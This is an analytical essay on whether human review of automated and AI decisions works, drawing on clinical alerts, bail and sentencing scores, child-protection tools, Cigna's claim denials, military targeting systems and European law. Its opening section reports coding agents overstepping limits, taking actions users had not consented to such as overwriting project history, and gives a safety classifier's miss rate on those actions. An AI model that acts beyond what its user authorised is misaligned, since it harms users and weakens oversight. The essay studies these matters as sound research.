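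Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that reviews commands in auto mode. On 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

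In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who were skipping all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who was carefully checking each action.

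### Comparing users who chose different modes

Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data analysis. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

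Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the two modes also requires their flagging rates, which Anthropic doesn't give. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 4,000 in auto mode, the flagged sessions would include 63 with serious harm under manual approval and 96 in auto mode. Auto mode would have more flagged sessions with serious harm, as a share of all sessions, whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

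The user may also never have been asked to approve the harmful action. Under manual approval, a user's standing rules can let a Python script run without asking them, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules and checks the script. Some of the 6.3% could therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed. Those cases would be a reason to distrust standing rules, but little evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

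The users also differ, since auto mode was not yet the default in May and June and the people in it had mostly chosen it. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the figure at over 40% for people who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users may write clearer instructions and keep better backups, which would make any mode look safer, but they may also take on more ambitious tasks, which would make it look less safe. Comparing the same people on similar tasks would remove some of these differences, and assigning the mode at random would deal with the rest.

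### Medical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have kept similar records for decades, but in their case software checks the human's decision. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software shows an alert if it detects a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Most of this software uses fixed rules, not machine learning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

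Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) went further and had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Their records covered about 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients, who overrode 53% of them. About half of the overrides were appropriate, but the average hides an enormous difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
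| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the two kinds of alert at similar rates, but they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. A manager who saw only the override rates would miss this difference. Reducing the overall rate would therefore have been a poor goal. Removing unhelpful allergy alerts would have saved time at little risk, while the kidney alerts needed more attention.

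Repetition partly explains why clinicians dismiss alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders about recommended care were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and 10% less likely with each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

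The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, as they would have if exposure alone had dulled them. Their responses seem to have depended on how informative the alerts were. A user whose coding agent requests approval sixty times for commands of the same kind may learn to ignore the prompt in a similar way, and a rest break would do little to prevent that.

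### Judges who disagree with a risk score

American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Judges usually make the final decision, and researchers can compare their decisions with the recommendations in thousands of cases. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, which introduced scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison.

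The scores influenced sentencing. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, although the two groups were almost identical. Still, fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

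Age explains much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The courts' adoption of the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Simulations in the later, published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) suggest that strict adherence would have meant less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for the young.

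Whether these overrides were errors depends on what sentencing is for. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame may accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores influenced judges most, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than black defendants with the same scores.

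Agreement with a recommendation can be just as misleading. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software recommended either cash bail or release on a signature in every case, but the judge saw the recommendation in only a random half of them. The other half shows how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

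| Software's recommendation | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing the software's recommendation raised the agreement rate by only 5.6 points, to 75.5%, so the high rate does not by itself show heavy reliance on the software. Similarly, if a developer would have run 95 of 100 commands without an agent suggesting them, approving 97 of them when prompted is weak evidence that the agent influenced the developer.

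The trial also shows how random assignment gets round the selective label problem. Let q be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, and let R be the share who were released that way and did stay out of trouble. Unnecessary cash bail then amounts to q − R. Nobody can observe q, but it is the same in both halves of the trial apart from chance, so it cancels:

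$$(q - R_{\text{shown}}) - (q - R_{\text{hidden}}) = R_{\text{hidden}} - R_{\text{shown}}$$

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the software's recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions. Following the software in every case would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

Kentucky's experience suggests that the way a system words its output can matter more than its predictions. Judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that they not require money for bail in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. They could overrule it by giving the court officer on the telephone a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used records of about 131,000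 bail decisions to compare these cases with high-risk ones, which had no recommendation.

Before the change, judges set bail without money in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The change raised this rate by 15 percentage points. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. The rate also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although the score could have added little to what the judge already knew about them.

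Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, although the court records don't show what judges and officers said to each other. If the explanation is right, a "recommended" label on an AI agent's proposal could raise approvals without changing anyone's opinion of the proposal.

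Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation has considerable power. Kentucky's recommendation covered scores below 14 out of 24, or 90% of cases. A cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have been about 4. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Frequent overrides can mean that people are correcting a system's decisions or making them worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used bail decisions from an American city between 2016 and 2020 to investigate which was happening. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of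 defendants. On average, the rate of misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The better judges seemed to draw on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems. The weaker ones reacted to irrelevant events, such as hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a violent felony while on release, after which they released fewer of the next, unrelated defendants. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, so a court couldn't have picked the better judges by seniority.

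Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. This is a useful check on the experiments on automation bias, but it may not apply to newer systems. Most of the scores come from simple formulas with a few inputs. If one defendant goes on to reoffend or miss court and another doesn't, typical bail tools rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time. Judges have good reason to doubt such a tool, and it can't respond to their objections.

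### Child-protection workers and wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home reaches 18, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

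Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for information that existed, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. The wrong scores were similar to errors planted in an experiment, but they appeared in real cases, where there was no test for workers to suspect.

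Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers correctly overrode the tool in many such cases. "Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. Most of the differences were small. Still, the finding is hard to explain if workers were simply following the scores.

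The call workers could notice when a score didn't fit the case because each had heard or read the allegation, which the model didn't use, and could look up the family's records. A worker who hears that a child has a broken arm, for example, can tell that a score of 3 is irrelevant. In the earlier trial, by contrast, the pathologists and their AI worked from the same slide and tended to miss the same things.

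*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 reports in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of reports, they could also consult a score for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. The study measured outcomes with hospital records, which the agency had no part in keeping and which covered children whether or not anyone investigated.

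Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although teams investigated the same share of reports as before and didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and left more time for what had changed since. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have. They used a simulation for this comparison because the law didn't allow a trial in which the software decided.

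A third study found benefits through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a risk score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These reports are a less independent measure than hospital records, because moving a child to a foster home may make another report less likely even if the child is no safer.

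These workers had their own evidence and a few minutes for each case, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial also had colleagues to argue with. A developer at an approval prompt usually lacks these advantages. The court in Dane County also had its own evidence, and the score made no measurable difference there, but Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge.

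### What happens to the reviewer over the years

A reviewer who is good at the job today may not stay good at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could. Operators who had once run the process by hand now monitored a computer and took over when it failed. Skills fade without practice, yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

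Bainbridge also foresaw a problem with the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned the process by running it themselves, but their successors would never have that chance. Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult, because companies install computers partly to make decisions faster, or from more information, than a person can. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks reasonable.

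The best-known recent measurement of lost skill comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients.

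A drop of six percentage points in three months among experienced doctors is alarming, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those done with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. If the doctors did lose skill, it happened while they were still doing the examinations themselves, and someone who only approves an agent's finished work gets even less practice.

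Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and building up knowledge, the skills they need to judge what the agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled with even simple faults. The harm may be greatest for beginners, who might never acquire these skills. If companies train the next model on hasty approvals, they are more likely to reward work that only looks good.

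The argument is better supported for people who use AI than for people who oversee it. Much of the evidence concerns people who had an AI do part of their own task, such as writing an essay, or comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and compare how many bad proposals they caught at the start and at the end.

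Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes, and that training on users' preferences can reward fluent, confident answers that discourage checking. Another objection is that better explanations and audit logs will solve the problem. They agree that these tools are necessary, but argue that reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that are fading, and that no interface can make up for an employer choosing an unqualified or exhausted reviewer.

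The objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, is harder to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point describes a harder task but doesn't show that people can't learn it. Virginia's judges did adapt, in that they used the risk scores less over time. They also kept deciding every sentence themselves, so they kept practising the skill they needed to disagree with the scores.

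## Press investigations, official inquiries and court rulings

Journalists, investigators and courts can interview the people involved and obtain internal documents. This sometimes reveals what a reviewer could see and what their employer expected of them, which logs rarely record.

Press investigations, official inquiries and court rulings can show how human review failed in a particular place, but not how common such failures are, because people rarely leak evidence that reviewers did their job well. Sources also have their own interests, since a former employee may want to shift the blame and a company or an army may want to avoid it. Court rulings also need careful reading, because a company can lose for failing to prove that its review was genuine, even if the court never learned exactly what the reviewers did.

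### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna had a list, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and sent it to a company doctor to sign. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took about 10 seconds.

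Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same period. One doctor refused 121,000 of the claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

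Before a doctor saw a claim, the list already specified which treatments suited which illnesses, and the software had flagged the claims that broke the rule. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received didn't even include the patient's race and gender. Extra time alone would have achieved little, because a doctor could have looked at the same two codes for five minutes and still not known why the patient needed the test.

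Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid the bill.

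The system also changed which claims were worth refusing. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led its development, said that Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. Former executives put the cost of processing an ordinary refusal at a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than it saved, so the expense of review had protected these patients from refusals even though no doctor looked at their claims.

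Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It also disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Former Cigna doctors said that the figures in the company's spreadsheet were all refusals. Muney argued that the system identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

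The reporters didn't establish how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. If the list was medically sound, careful reviewers might have changed few of them. Maryland's insurance regulator raised a separate concern, that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires doctors to be objective and flexible in each case.

### Lavender

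In the second case, reviewers reportedly had more time for each decision, but their mistakes could kill people. +972 Magazine (2024), an Israeli publication, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that the army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

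Lavender gave people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, so whoever set the cut-off decided how many names reached a reviewer. The officers said that analysts at first used the system only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and gave officers general approval to adopt the lists. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind a name or find out why the system had chosen it. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

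That check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake. It couldn't catch a man who wasn't a militant. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list wrongly, and a reviewer who checked only their sex would have approved nearly all the men among them. (The 37,000 are people the system marked, not people the army attacked.)

Testing a sample is a reasonable way to measure a system's average accuracy, and many organisations that rely on human review never do it. But the test could not show which names were wrong. According to the officers, the army relied on the list's overall accuracy instead of assessing each person on it.

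The army disputes this account. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the data was only advisory and humans still made the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, which had received +972's material, the army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said army rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

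Both sides could be partly right, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of what reviewers opened and how long they took would help settle the dispute, but the public has only the officers' accounts and the army's denial.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. At least 157 people died, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war.

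*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg. American databases still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The walls separating the school from the neighbouring base appear to have been complete by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019, an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

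Military staff entered the site, along with other candidates, into the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported targeting platform made by Palantir. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. No published account gives the time anyone spent on the school itself. But American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time to confirm targets.

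The officials said that some users had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why they thought it would. That expectation is a form of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the users were relying on a check that Palantir didn't think it had agreed to provide. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

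Other reports put less weight on AI. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Intelligence officers are supposed to make that kind of comparison when targeting data is old, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

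These explanations are compatible. An out-of-date record could have misled people without any AI, and nobody has shown that the strike depended on Maven. But faster planning leaves people less time to notice an error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that an AI system that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

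Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, the specialists most likely to challenge the assumption, reviewed the site before the strike. According to Torpey, these teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had gone from ten people to one. Two Israeli officials also told The Washington Post (2026) that their army had not cross-checked the target.

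*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike. This is plausible but reveals little about control, because a person who relied on the database record to approve the target would have thought they were approving an attack on a military base.

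The Pentagon gave its inquiry into the Iran school strike to a general from outside Central Command, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command has held it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Democratic senators demanded in July that the findings be released within a week. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Most of what the public knows about the role of AI in the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own part of the organisation.

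In September, a separate United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, Torpey reports. The mission did not settle what part AI had played. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report, and a senior American official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

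### Who takes the blame

When a system with a human reviewer fails, it is easy to blame the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person blamed to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

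The first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, and the lone safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

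The driver deserved some of the blame, because watching the road could have prevented the death. But a company that gives one person hours of dull monitoring can expect lapses, and punishing the driver doesn't change the job.

Cigna's doctors were in a similarly mixed position. They had the authority to open a file, but Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. A reviewer in the Minab case who saw only the old record would have had much less opportunity to avoid the mistake. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such a reviewer might have the causal power to stop a strike but not the knowledge to see why they should. A fair investigation has to examine what each person could have known, and then who decided the pace, the staffing and the contents of the database.

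### How the law tests whether review is real

European law limits automated decisions, so courts sometimes have to decide whether a human really took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

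The rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, such a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor like those at Cigna would meet the first two requirements but not the third, because he or she would not have opened the file.

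A reviewer may also defer to the machine without intending to. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites the researchers Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls. In Spatola's own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. An official who passes the legal test at first might therefore not deserve to pass it after months of using such a system.

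In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the earlier steps of a decision in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores while lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also pointed out that SCHUFA's argument would leave the woman without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

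This is important because it extends the law to pre-selection, which the formal models call agenda control. A company can't escape Article 22 just because a person at another company gives the final approval. In February 2025, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data to reach its result. That case concerned an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month.

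It may be hard to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score. Frequent agreement between the two isn't enough, because the judge's decisions in the Dane County bail trial matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge had never seen. Applicants with a low score but an otherwise strong file would provide better evidence. If the lender approves none of them, the score in effect determines the decision.

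Uber closed the accounts of several drivers from Britain and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud. It said that members of a specialist team had reviewed each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or explained its reviewers' qualifications. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated and held that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them. Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review.

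The ruling against Uber gives companies a reason to keep evidence of what their reviewers do, such as which material they opened and when they overruled the software. It doesn't prove that Uber's reviewers approved everything without thinking, because an attentive team that kept poor records might also have lost.

Britain has since written this idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to predict or assess things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

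The same Act loosens the rules on fully automated decisions. It permits most of them if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. In many cases, the law now requires human involvement only after the decision, and only if somebody asks for it.

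Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

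Awareness may be the weakest part of this list. In the Pakistan trial, flawed suggestions lowered physicians' scores despite their training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility on providers, since the design of the task and the workplace also contributes to the bias. A provider can display a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many cases an employer gives each reviewer. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

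Nobody yet knows how regulators will enforce Article 14. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a system such as Lavender or Maven when used that way.

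### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These laws assume that a suitable person in suitable conditions can oversee an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) tested that assumption against the research. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including legislation, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about two well-known types of risk assessment. Twenty of them take the least demanding approach, which is to restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Article 22 is the best-known example. Others emphasise the human's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and the most demanding require human input to be "meaningful".

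In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limitations. The ruling relied on judges' discretion, so judges must decide how much weight to give a score whose formula the company keeps secret.

Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, even when a policy demands meaningful involvement. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss the evidence mostly express doubts. The second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the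 official who used it, much as Elish observed in accidents.

The first objection applies more to the testers who approved most of the planted dangerous commands than to the child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who often overrode wrong scores. People can oversee an algorithm when they have their own evidence and time to use it. The second objection still applies to any policy that requires a human overseer but doesn't require that the overseer have that evidence and time.

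Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than abandon human oversight or ban algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Adding a reviewer wouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. The agency would also need evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

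A benefits office, for example, might have to test its officials on a few hundred old cases, some with planted errors, before it adopted a system for recommending refusals. If the officials caught only one error in ten, the office couldn't present their review as a safeguard. Under most of the policies in Green's survey, the office could install the system first and might never run the test.

This moves the main decision from individual cases to whether to adopt the system, which people have months to consider instead of seconds. But they are still deciding on a plan that somebody else wrote. The agency chooses which evidence to present and which alternatives to mention, much like the school board in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and the public may accept a poor system if the alternative is a two-year backlog. The evidence also goes out of date, since a test of last year's model reveals little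 about how officials will respond to a new version that makes fewer and subtler errors. And the proposal covers only governments, so it wouldn't reach a private insurer such as Cigna, while military secrecy would make it very difficult for the public to approve a targeting system.

### Review as a route to accountability and appeal

The main reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Green acknowledges the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement. A rule treats cases the same way if they look the same in its data, whereas a person can hear why one of them is different. On this view, someone facing the loss of a job or a benefit is owed a hearing even if it rarely changes the outcome.

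Van Terheyden's case supports this argument. Neither the software nor the first doctor had looked at his medical record, but he could insist that somebody read it. Each successful appeal also identifies a mistaken refusal, which ordinary logs do not, and an insurer that studied these cases could correct its list for everyone. Requiring a named doctor's signature helped too, because Cigna counted the cases each doctor handled and reporters used those counts to show how little review was taking place.

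The benefit depends on how many people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against refusals of this kind, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. If one refusal in ten was wrong, there would be 30,000 mistakes, and half would stand even if every appeal came from a wrongly refused patient and succeeded. The people who appeal are also likely to be those with the most time, confidence and knowledge, and van Terheyden was a physician. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to make them easy, and should check a random sample of the decisions that nobody contests.

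The person who hears the appeal must also be able to reach a different answer. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another Cigna doctor and failed. The second went to an outsider who read the whole record. A legal right to human intervention is much less useful if the reviewer has the same information and employer as whoever made the first decision.

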